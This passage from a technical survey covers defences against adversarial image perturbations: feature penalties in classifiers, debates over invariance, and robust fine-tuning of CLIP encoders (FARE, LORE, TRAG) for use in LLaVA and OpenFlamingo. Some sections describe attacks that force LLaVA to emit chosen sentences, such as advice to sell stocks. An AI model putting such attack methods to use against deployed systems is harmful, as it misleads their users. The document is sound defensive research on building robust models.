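| Fine-tuning alone | 84.08 / 45.36 | 87.54 / 48.74 |
| + feature penalty | 85.11 / 46.01 | 88.52 / 50.20 |
| + noisy replay | 85.52 / 45.29 | 88.94 / 48.63 |
| + both (ARREST) | 86.63 / 46.14 | 90.24 / 50.20 |

On the wide network, most of the gain in robustness comes from starting with a trained network, though the baseline is the old network of Mądry and colleagues. The feature penalty and noisy replay together added 2.6 to 2.7 points of clean accuracy. ARREST is close to AR-AT on the wide network and about 3 points less robust on the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 it shows the same pattern as AR-AT. Its clean accuracy is high, at 73.05%, but its robust accuracy of 24.32% is below that of TRADES.

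Suzuki and colleagues also changed the target while keeping the same fine-tuning without replay. Matching the teacher's logits gave 87.45% clean accuracy and 49.62% under AutoAttack, and matching its features gave 88.52% and 50.20%. Features had a larger advantage here than in the asymmetric TRADES experiment. However, the logit penalty's weight came from the LBGAT paper, which used quite different training, so better tuning might close the gap. Squared and absolute errors came within 0.2 points of the angular distance on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy, so the choice of distance hardly mattered.

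Suzuki and colleagues measured how well each network preserves the teacher's features. The cosine similarity on clean images was 0.90 for ARREST, 0.75 for fine-tuning alone and 0.26 for adversarial training from scratch. Only the comparison among the fine-tuned networks is informative. Suzuki and colleagues take the 0.26 as a sign that adversarial training distorts the features, but two ordinary networks with different random starts would also have a low cosine similarity, because nothing makes the same feature stand for the same thing in both.

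### Separating out the confused features

In 2025, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, reported that the distance between clean and attacked features tends to grow during this kind of fine-tuning, even with ARREST. They assume that attacked features are a mixture of intrinsic features, which help classification, and confused ones, which the attack has altered. Their method, AFD, places two linear blocks side by side after the penultimate layer and trains them in three steps:

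1. The second block learns to produce features that the classifier assigns to the most likely wrong class. This step changes only that block.
2. A penalty pushes the first block's output away from the second's, with a stop-gradient on the second.
3. The label loss and a penalty like ARREST's train the first block's output to give the right class and to match the frozen teacher's clean features.

After training, Zhou and colleagues discard the second block and multiply the first into the last layer's weights, so the final network has its original size. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two blocks raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.4 points over plain fine-tuning, the teacher's features by 1.3, and the full method by 1.9, to 47.40%. Clean accuracy was 84.88%. Training took 25 minutes, including the initial ordinary training, compared with 106 minutes for TRADES.

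On a WRN-34-10, AFD reached 88.08% clean accuracy and 51.62% under AutoAttack. It was more robust than Zhou and colleagues' own run of ARREST (88.42% and 49.45%) and beat their run of TRADES (85.68% and 49.22%) on both measures. However, both baselines are weaker than the published ones. The original TRADES network reached 53.08% under AutoAttack, so AFD is 1.5 points less robust and 3.2 points more accurate on clean images.

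The separation is only partial. On CIFAR-100 the second block still classified 58.17% of clean images correctly, compared with 65.69% for the first, even though training had steered it towards wrong classes. The blocks may therefore help for a simpler reason than isolating what the attack has confused.

### Networks without batch normalisation

AR-AT relies on separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and Waseda and colleagues say that it may not carry over directly to networks without batch normalisation, such as transformers, which normalise each image on its own. Networks whose normalisation doesn't use batch averages also have trouble learning from clean and attacked images together, which suggests that mixed averages are not the real problem. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with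 two such kinds of normalisation, and robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. Giving clean and attacked images their own scales and offsets restored robust accuracy, which agrees with the later findings of Zhang and colleagues.

A transformer needs even fewer separate parameters for clean and attacked images. The ViT-B16 processes an image as a sequence of patches plus one extra learned vector, the classification token. Rebuffi and colleagues gave it one token for clean images and another for attacked ones, which added 768 parameters to 86 million. With the clean token, the network reached 83.56% accuracy on clean images, 0.9 points more than after ordinary training. With the attacked-image token, its accuracy was 49.87% under 40-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, close to that of a network trained only on attacked images.

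The two figures come from different settings of the network, so the user has to choose one setting or use a weighted average of the tokens, which gives intermediate results. AR-AT avoids this choice by using its penalty to improve clean accuracy in the robust setting. In a transformer, separate tokens could replace AR-AT's separate normalisation layers, but Rebuffi and colleagues trained without a feature penalty, so they didn't test the combination.

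## Should features stay fixed under attack?

Nearly every penalty described so far trains a network to change its features less when an attacker changes the image. Several papers argue that this aim is wrong or can be taken too far.

### Similarity and accuracy

Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The table adds the angle corresponding to each similarity and the sum of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. MART is a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to images when the network assigns their correct label a low probability.

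| Training | Cosine similarity | Angle | Clean plus AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive penalty | 0.9985 | 3.1° | 129.43 |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 14.2° | 129.79 |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 19.1° | 136.84 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.9423 | 19.6° | 126.19 |
| MART | 0.9390 | 20.1° | 129.98 |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 22.5° | 133.86 |

The two networks with the most stable features have lower combined accuracy than AR-AT and LBGAT. Less stability doesn't reliably improve combined accuracy either, since standard adversarial training has almost the same similarity as AR-AT but the lowest combined accuracy of the six networks. The correlation between similarity and combined accuracy across the six is −0.31, which means little with so few points.

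Waseda and colleagues conclude that AR-AT achieves both high invariance and high accuracy. But its cosine similarity is only 0.003 above that of standard adversarial training, so the table is weak evidence that invariance produced the extra 10.7 points of accuracy. LBGAT's low similarity is unsurprising, since its robust network never sees clean images during training. The similarities are also hard to compare across networks, because a feature that is large for every image raises the cosine, and a 19-degree angle matters more when a network's classes lie close together.

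### Networks that ignore too much

An older objection is that a classifier can fail by not responding to a change that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an image altered so that its true class changes but the network's response does not. The response can be the features at some layer, the logits or the predicted label.

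Jacobsen and colleagues found such images with an invertible network, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits for ImageNet's classes, and the rest do not affect the classification. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The picture looked like the second image but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

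"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes this invariance to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. The researchers added one pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on these images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. To address this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs not used for classification, while the main network learned to remove label information from those outputs. In the invertible network, this reduced the error on the test images from 57.1% to 34.7%.

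These networks were trained in the standard way and the changes to the images had no size limit, so the results don't directly concern feature penalties. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the idea with a limit on the size of the changes. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

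At a budget of 0.4, the automatic attack succeeded on 37% of images and the handmade one on 88%. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy at this budget. The network gave 96% of the automatically altered images their original label, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee was correct, but it covered images that no longer showed the original digit.

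Adversarial training made this kind of error more common. On images that had changed class within a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also found that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

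How far this applies to CIFAR-10 depends on the budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on that dataset, and they suspect that defences aimed at 32/255 are too invariant. In a human study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that a minority of attacked images change class even at the usual budget of 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues also say that their result implies nothing about a network's feature layers. They cite work showing that undefended networks often give nearly the same logits to two images of different classes, and that such pairs are hard to find in robust networks. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce the invariance to changes of unlimited size that Jacobsen and colleagues found, even as it increases invariance to changes within the budget.

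### Letting the probabilities move

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make a subtler objection, which applies even when no attack changes the true class. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true class probabilities for an image and $p(x)$ the network's. Standard adversarial training in effect minimises the first of these errors, and Pang and colleagues propose the second:

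$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Minimising the first error requires local invariance, where the prediction stays the same everywhere within the budget, while minimising the second requires local equivariance, where the prediction changes as the true probabilities do.

Suppose two equally common images are within each other's budget, and the true probability of cat is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. A network that outputs exactly these values has an average error of 0.135 under the first definition, because the worst case compares each image's true probability with the prediction for the other. A network that outputs 0.8 for both is wrong about both images, yet its average error under the same definition is only 0.032. Under the second definition, the correct network has an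 error of zero.

Nobody knows $p^*(x')$ for real images, so training can't minimise the second error directly. Pang and colleagues instead relate the two through the triangle inequality. If a true distance $D$ replaces the KL divergence, with $R_{\text{inv}}$ and $R_{\text{eq}}$ for the two errors, then

$$|R_{\text{inv}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{eq}} \;\le\; R_{\text{inv}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} D\big(p^*(x), p^*(x')\big)$$

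The constant $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Reducing $R_{\text{inv}}$ lowers the upper bound on $R_{\text{eq}}$, but once $R_{\text{inv}}$ falls below $C$, the lower bound starts to rise. In a one-dimensional example with $C \approx 0.12$, the equivariance error began to grow at about that point.

In practice, Pang and colleagues replace the KL divergence in TRADES with a squared error between probabilities. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%. The new penalty still pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one, so the comparison doesn't test equivariance. The gains may come from how squared error weights different images.

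The proposal also keeps more invariance than its name suggests. Pang and colleagues assume that the correct label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, and object only to holding the class probabilities constant as well.

### Movement in proportion to the perturbation

Two later papers apply similar reasoning to features. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) compared how far perturbations moved the logits of test images in a ResNet-18. When they added random noise to the inputs of an ordinary network, the logits of misclassified images moved further than those of the others. In an adversarially trained network under PGD, the logits of misclassified images moved less. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned the misclassified images too well and that the decision boundary is in the wrong place.

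A simpler reading is that images near the boundary need only a small shift to change label. In either case, shrinking the shift may help less on these images than moving the boundary away from them.

Their penalty compares the logits $z$ at the clean image, at the attacked image $x'$ and at a point $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x' - x)$ between them:

$$\Big\| \frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{\alpha} - \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1-\alpha} \Big\|^2$$

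With the default $\alpha = 1/2$, this is 16 times the squared distance between the halfway logits and the average of the logits at the two ends. It is zero when the logits move in a straight line at constant speed.

Wang and colleagues extend this target to every layer in *Robust Alignment*. If $h_\xi$ is the output of layer $\xi$ and $\Delta = x' - x$, they ask that

$$h_\xi(x + \mu\Delta) - h_\xi(x) = \mu\,\big(h_\xi(x') - h_\xi(x)\big) \quad \text{for all } \mu \in [0, 1]$$

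Half the perturbation should therefore produce half the change in the features. They also say the predicted label must stay the same, but the equation doesn't ensure this. It is satisfied by features that never change, and also by features that change at a constant rate and cross the decision boundary.

Wang and colleagues were motivated by their experiment on boundary samples, the training images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can flip. For these images, the strength of the training attack affected clean accuracy but had little effect on robustness. They infer that full-strength perturbations of these images act as noise, and that the network's features are misaligned with its inputs. But the experiment measured only accuracy and did not examine the features. An image that a perturbation of 0.8 pixel levels can flip is also very hard to protect against one of 8, so training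 on the full attack may simply be wasted on it.

### The interpolation regulariser

The regulariser, called DICAR, starts from two random crops or reflections of the same image, $\dot{x}$ and $\ddot{x}$. It attacks both, blends the attacked copies in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and compares the prediction for the blend with the same blend of the clean predictions:

$$\mathrm{JS}\Big( p\big(\lambda \dot{x}' + (1-\lambda)\ddot{x}'\big) \,\Big\|\, \lambda p(\dot{x}) + (1-\lambda)p(\ddot{x}) \Big)$$

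JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the network gives cat a probability of 0.9 for one clean copy and 0.8 for the other, and $\lambda$ is 0.7, the target for the blend is 0.87.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a squared loss and a budget approaching zero, such a term penalises only second and higher derivatives, so it does not penalise a prediction that changes linearly between the two copies. At a realistic budget, the attacks also shift the left side but not the right, and the term penalises that shift as well. When $\lambda$ is 1, the term is the divergence between an attacked prediction and its clean counterpart, as in TRADES but with JS in place of KL. Training draws $\lambda$ from a distribution that favours the ends of its range, with about 28% of draws within 0.1 of 0 or 1. DICAR therefore still encourages the invariance that Robust Alignment argues against, although it acts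 on predictions rather than features.

The full method, RAAT, trains on the label loss for attacked images and adds DICAR with weight 1 for images the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies an image under the weakened attack, the label loss uses that attack instead of the full one. TRADES computes its label loss on clean images and has no such exception.

The table lists clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, both averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is related to DICAR but purely invariant, and it makes the predictions for two attacked copies of the same input agree.

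| Dataset and network | TRADES (%) | Cons-AT (%) | RAAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 |
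| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 |

RAAT beats TRADES on both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in four of the six rows. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the gain over TRADES is in clean accuracy. RAAT also consistently beats Cons-AT under AutoAttack, but by less than a percentage point, and its clean accuracy is sometimes lower. Most of RAAT's advantage over TRADES therefore doesn't depend on letting features change under attack.

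The TRADES baseline is also fairly weak. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained for the same number of epochs with the same $\beta$ of 6, was 1.5 points more robust than that baseline. Their squared-error version beat RAAT under AutoAttack at almost the same clean accuracy. AR-AT, which does penalise feature movement, beat RAAT on both clean accuracy and robustness with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it was 9 points more accurate on clean images but 2.3 points less robust.

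RAAT did better when built on ReBAT, a stronger method that averages weights. In a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this version raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%.

### Size and straightness

The predicted label has to stay the same under attack, which limits how far the features can move. If they move further than the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the prediction may change, even if the movement is proportional to the perturbation. Existing penalties already allow some movement. TRADES doesn't penalise movement in directions that don't affect the prediction, and AR-AT's predictor lets attacked features differ from clean ones in predictable ways.

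Much of the disagreement comes from treating the size of the movement and its straightness as one property. Suppose the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 4 on a clean picture of a cat. The table shows four ways this gap could change as the perturbation grows. Movement is the squared change in the gap from start to end, and bend is the squared difference between the gap at the halfway point and the average of its start and end values.

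| Lead when clean, halfway, attacked | Movement | Bend | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 0 | Kept |
| 4, 4, 1 | 9 | 2.25 | Kept |
| 4, 0, −4 | 64 | 0 | Lost |

Penalising movement discourages the harmless change in the second row, while penalising bend allows the harmful change in the last row. Neither penalty applies to the first row. Straightness also makes gradient masking less likely, because the gradient at the clean image then predicts the effect of the full perturbation. Feature scattering, whose logits changed far from linearly, is an example of the masking that can occur without straightness.

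The two aims conflict when the true probabilities change within the budget, because a penalty on movement pushes towards a prediction that is wrong for the attacked image. We don't know how often this happens at 8/255, because the constant $C$ is unknown for real images.

Wang and Liu's results suggest that the conflict is mild in practice. They added their straightness penalty to TRADES, which already limits how far predictions move. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 55.39% to 57.50% and AutoAttack accuracy from 24.51% to 25.05%. On Tiny ImageNet, they rose by 2.0 and 0.3 points respectively. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.35 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.15. If straight movement and small movement were incompatible, combining them should have caused a larger loss of accuracy.

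## Feature penalties for pretrained image encoders

The methods described so far protect classifiers, where stable features matter only because they help keep the predicted label correct. A pretrained image encoder has no fixed set of classes and outputs a vector of features, called an embedding, which other systems use for their own tasks. The goal is then to keep the embedding itself stable under attack, so a feature penalty can be the whole training objective.

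### CLIP and TeCoA

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To sort pictures into cats, dogs and frogs, a user embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the chosen classes. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use CLIP's image encoder, passing its features to a language model that describes pictures or answers questions about them. An attack on the encoder can therefore affect all these uses.

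Adversarial training with ordinary class labels would break the link between the two encoders, as *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for such models, explains. TeCoA, introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), keeps the text encoder in the loss. With $f$ for the image encoder and $s_j$ for the text embedding of class $j$, it minimises

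$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, s_y)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, s_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. This is standard adversarial training with text embeddings as fixed class weights.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with TeCoA. The only text TeCoA trains on is ImageNet's class names, so it can distort how image embeddings relate to other text. It also ignores the embedding's norm, which matters when a vision-language model uses the embedding without normalising it.

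### The FARE loss

Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and fine-tunes $f$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|^2$$

The maximum includes the case $\delta = 0$, so the loss is at least $\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|^2$. A small loss therefore guarantees that the new encoder gives clean images nearly their original embeddings. It also guarantees robustness, because by the triangle inequality an attack can move the new embedding by at most $2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$.

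TRADES uses separate terms for the clean label loss and the change under attack. The equivalent for an encoder would be

$$\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|^2 + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

With $\beta = 1$, this sum is between half and five times the FARE loss, so making either small makes the other small. But FARE has no $\beta$ to set the balance, and its only control is the training budget.

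FARE resembles the teacher-based training of classifiers but has no label loss. Its fixed target prevents two failures of ordinary feature penalties, because shrinking all the embeddings or giving every image the same one would move them away from their targets and raise the loss. As with TRADES, the attack must start from a random perturbation, because the two encoders are identical when fine-tuning begins.

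Keeping an image's embedding $f(x)$ close to its original embedding $f_0(x)$ protects zero-shot classification for any set of classes. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most $2\|f(x) - f_0(x)\| / \|f_0(x)\|$. If the embedding moves by 5% of its original length, no similarity can change by more than 0.1.

### FARE and TeCoA compared

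Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder for two epochs on ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets. The attack combines the two self-adjusting PGD components of AutoAttack, with 100 steps each.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean (%) | Attack at 2/255 (%) | Attack at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
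| Original CLIP | – | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is clean accuracy, where it leads by about 7 points at both training budgets. Under attacks at 4/255, FARE is 6.5 points less robust than TeCoA with the smaller training budget and 0.5 points more robust with the larger one. That 0.5-point lead comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which FARE scores about 50% with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, the two methods tie at about 31% robust accuracy.

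On ImageNet itself, TeCoA does better than FARE because it trained on the labels. With both methods trained at 4/255, TeCoA has 75.2% clean accuracy and 44.3% accuracy under attack at that budget, compared with 70.4% and 33.3% for FARE.

FARE has a clearer advantage when a vision-language model reuses the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else. The next table shows their results averaged over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The captioning scores are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100, so the averages aren't percentages.

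| Encoder | Training budget | LLaVA, clean / 2/255 / 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean / 2/255 / 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 / 2.3 / 1.0 | 53.0 / 1.0 / 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 / 28.3 / 19.0 | 46.4 / 17.9 / 13.3 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 / 33.2 / 20.1 | 51.4 / 19.7 / 11.9 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 / 33.1 / 24.0 | 41.9 / 16.5 / 13.7 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 / 36.2 / 26.3 | 47.5 / 18.4 / 14.3 |

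They also tried to force LLaVA to produce one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 10,000 attack steps on each of 25 images. With the original encoder, the attack always succeeded at 2/255. With either method's encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded, even at 4/255. Attacks of 500 steps were much less successful, so a short test would have made the defences look stronger than they are.

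### Capping the drift on clean images

FARE's single loss term can improve robustness while reducing fidelity to the original encoder on clean images. Suppose an embedding is a single number, the original encoder maps a clean image to 10, and an attack can lower that to 6. The FARE loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. If fine-tuning adds 2 to every output, the outputs range from 8 to 12 and the loss falls to (8 − 10)² = 4, but the clean embedding is now 12, as far from its target of 10 as the worst attacked embedding.

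Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, observed large drops in clean accuracy early in FARE training, especially at budgets of 8/255 and above. Adding a fixed penalty on clean drift gave a poor trade-off. Their method keeps the FARE loss but imposes a limit on each image:

$$\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|^2 \le \rho\,\|f_0(x)\|^2$$

In the example, $\rho = 0.01$ allows the clean value to drift by 1. The best permitted shift then gives values from 7 to 11 and a loss of 9.

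LORE enforces the limit by adding the excess drift to the loss, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(x)$. A small network predicts this weight from the original embedding. Training alternates between updating the encoder and updating this network, so that the weight rises where the drift exceeds the limit and falls elsewhere.

Khodabandeh and colleagues compared the methods on a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, again averaging over 13 zero-shot datasets. The original encoder had 64.0% clean accuracy.

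| Training budget | Method | Clean (%) | Attack at 1/255 (%) | Attack at 2/255 (%) | Attack at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | FARE | 60.0 | 35.6 | 17.0 | 1.8 |
| 1/255 | LORE | 60.5 | 38.7 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| 2/255 | FARE | 54.1 | 39.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |
| 2/255 | LORE | 57.0 | 42.5 | 29.6 | 10.8 |
| 4/255 | FARE | 44.7 | 37.2 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | LORE | 50.2 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |

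LORE's gain in robustness needs an explanation, because a constraint can't lower the best achievable FARE loss. Khodabandeh and colleagues suggest that the constraint keeps training away from poor solutions. The gain may also come from extra training, since LORE can update the encoder several times on each batch and the comparison matches the number of epochs, not updates.

LORE also works on DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. On the small version, with a training budget of 8/255, it raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 55.1% to 75.1% and accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 30.0% to 36.8%. With a training budget of 4/255, it gained 8 points on clean images but was very slightly less robust to attacks at 4/255.

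### Which directions should the penalty protect?

FARE penalises movement of the image embedding equally in every direction, whereas matching the original encoder's predictions over a list of texts penalises some directions more than others. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) shows that, for small shifts, this matching penalty reduces to the same kind of weighted distance that approximates TRADES, with text embeddings in place of class weights. If CLIP is confident that a picture shows a cat, the matching penalty barely restricts movement along directions that separate other animals.

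Their method, TRAG, estimates which directions carry meaning from the text encoder itself. It works as follows:

1. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, compute how the text embedding responds to small changes in the input word vectors. Directions with a stronger response get a larger weight.
2. For each clean image, average these weights over the class names, giving more influence to names that the original CLIP finds similar to the image.
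3. Fine-tune with the TeCoA loss plus a squared distance that uses the averaged weights.

Cui and colleagues compared TRAG with earlier methods on ViT-L/14, using a perturbation budget of 2/255 for training and testing. PMG-AFT combines a label loss with a penalty that keeps predictions close to the original encoder's, while AGFT uses the original encoder's predictions in place of labels. QT-AFT, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), uses detailed captions to guide the attack and matches features as FARE does. The classification columns show averages over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, and the last two columns show CIDEr scores for LLaVA's captions on COCO.

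| Method | Classification, clean (%) | Classification, attacked (%) | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.1 | 40.0 | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 63.9 | 43.4 | 93.1 | 35.8 |
| AGFT | 67.4 | 46.8 | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| FARE | 69.1 | 45.0 | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| QT-AFT | 69.1 | 45.4 | 117.9 | 71.3 |
| TRAG | 70.8 | 49.5 | 116.2 | 73.5 |

AGFT classifies attacked images more accurately than FARE, but LLaVA's captions under attack are far worse with AGFT's encoder than with FARE's. Matching predictions over class names evidently preserves too little of what a captioning model needs. This matching also ignores embedding length, but that probably isn't the main reason for the worse captions, since TRAG's penalty ignores length too.

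Cui and colleagues also tried different penalties on the smaller ViT-B/32, keeping the rest of TRAG's training the same. Matching features gave 58.7% clean accuracy and 34.4% under attack, matching predictions gave 54.8% and 34.9%, and TRAG's weighted distance gave 59.6% and 35.1%. The choice between features and predictions therefore affected clean accuracy much more than it had in Waseda and colleagues' classifiers. FARE reached 57.1% and 29.3%, so plain feature matching with a label loss achieved most of TRAG's lead in robustness over FARE, although the training schedules also differed.

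Among the methods Cui and colleagues measured, FARE kept attacked embeddings closest to the originals but did not preserve the most predictions. Under attack, it kept 39.7% of the original encoder's correct predictions, while TRAG kept 46.3% with a squared distance 40% larger. The classification attacks used only 20 steps, compared with 100 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, so longer attacks might lower both percentages.

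Other successors change the training data or combine existing methods. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that training on ImageNet classes departs from how CLIP was trained, so it fine-tunes on captioned images. In Cui and colleagues' comparison on such data, this method with a CLIP encoder reached 57.0% accuracy on clean images and 29.0% under attack, slightly below FARE's 59.4% and 30.1%. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder together and merges their weights. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that its method beats FARE on zero-shot classification under attack by an average of 1.2 points at 2/255 and 1.4 at 4/255.

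### A stronger test inside LLaVA

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that staying close to CLIP's original embedding limits robustness. They retrained FARE at 4/255 for higher-resolution images and compared it in LLaVA with encoders that have no such constraint. One of these, AdvXLCLIP-L, was adversarially trained from the start on web-scale captioned images. They trained LLaVA's other parts to work with each encoder.

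The table gives average caption scores and question-answering accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The single attack uses one reference caption, while the ensemble uses several and attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack | Captions, ensemble | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
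| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

FARE lost two-thirds of its remaining caption score when an ensemble of attacks replaced the single attack. Targeted attacks failed at 4/255 but largely succeeded at 8/255.

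The results don't show that the constraint causes FARE's weakness. AdvXLCLIP-L had no constraint, but it also had far more adversarial training on far more data. The ViT-B/16 had no constraint either, yet it did worse than FARE. Training LLaVA on attacks while keeping the original CLIP encoder lowered the clean caption score to 54.8 and left no robustness under the ensemble, so a robust encoder was essential.

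Malik and colleagues also measured how far attacks moved the image features that LLaVA's language model receives. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked features was 0.53 with the original CLIP and about 0.95 with AdvXLCLIP-L after LLaVA was trained on attacks. Adversarial training produced stable features without a feature penalty, as it does in classifiers.

### Robust adapters

An adapter is a small network added to a pretrained model, which can stay frozen during training. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) train one by perturbing the model's internal features. PGD changes the activations at an early layer to raise the label loss, and the adapter, placed at a later layer, learns to separate robust features, which survive the attack, from fragile ones. A triplet loss pulls the clean and attacked versions of the robust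 features together and pushes them away from the fragile ones. Starting the attack at the third layer instead of the pixels cut the time per batch from 1.19 to 0.44 seconds.

Wu and colleagues tested this on ordinary classifiers, not on CLIP. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the adapter kept 92.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 when the attacker could see the original network but not the adapter. Accuracy was only 2.5% when the attacker could see both, so the high figure depends on keeping the adapter secret.

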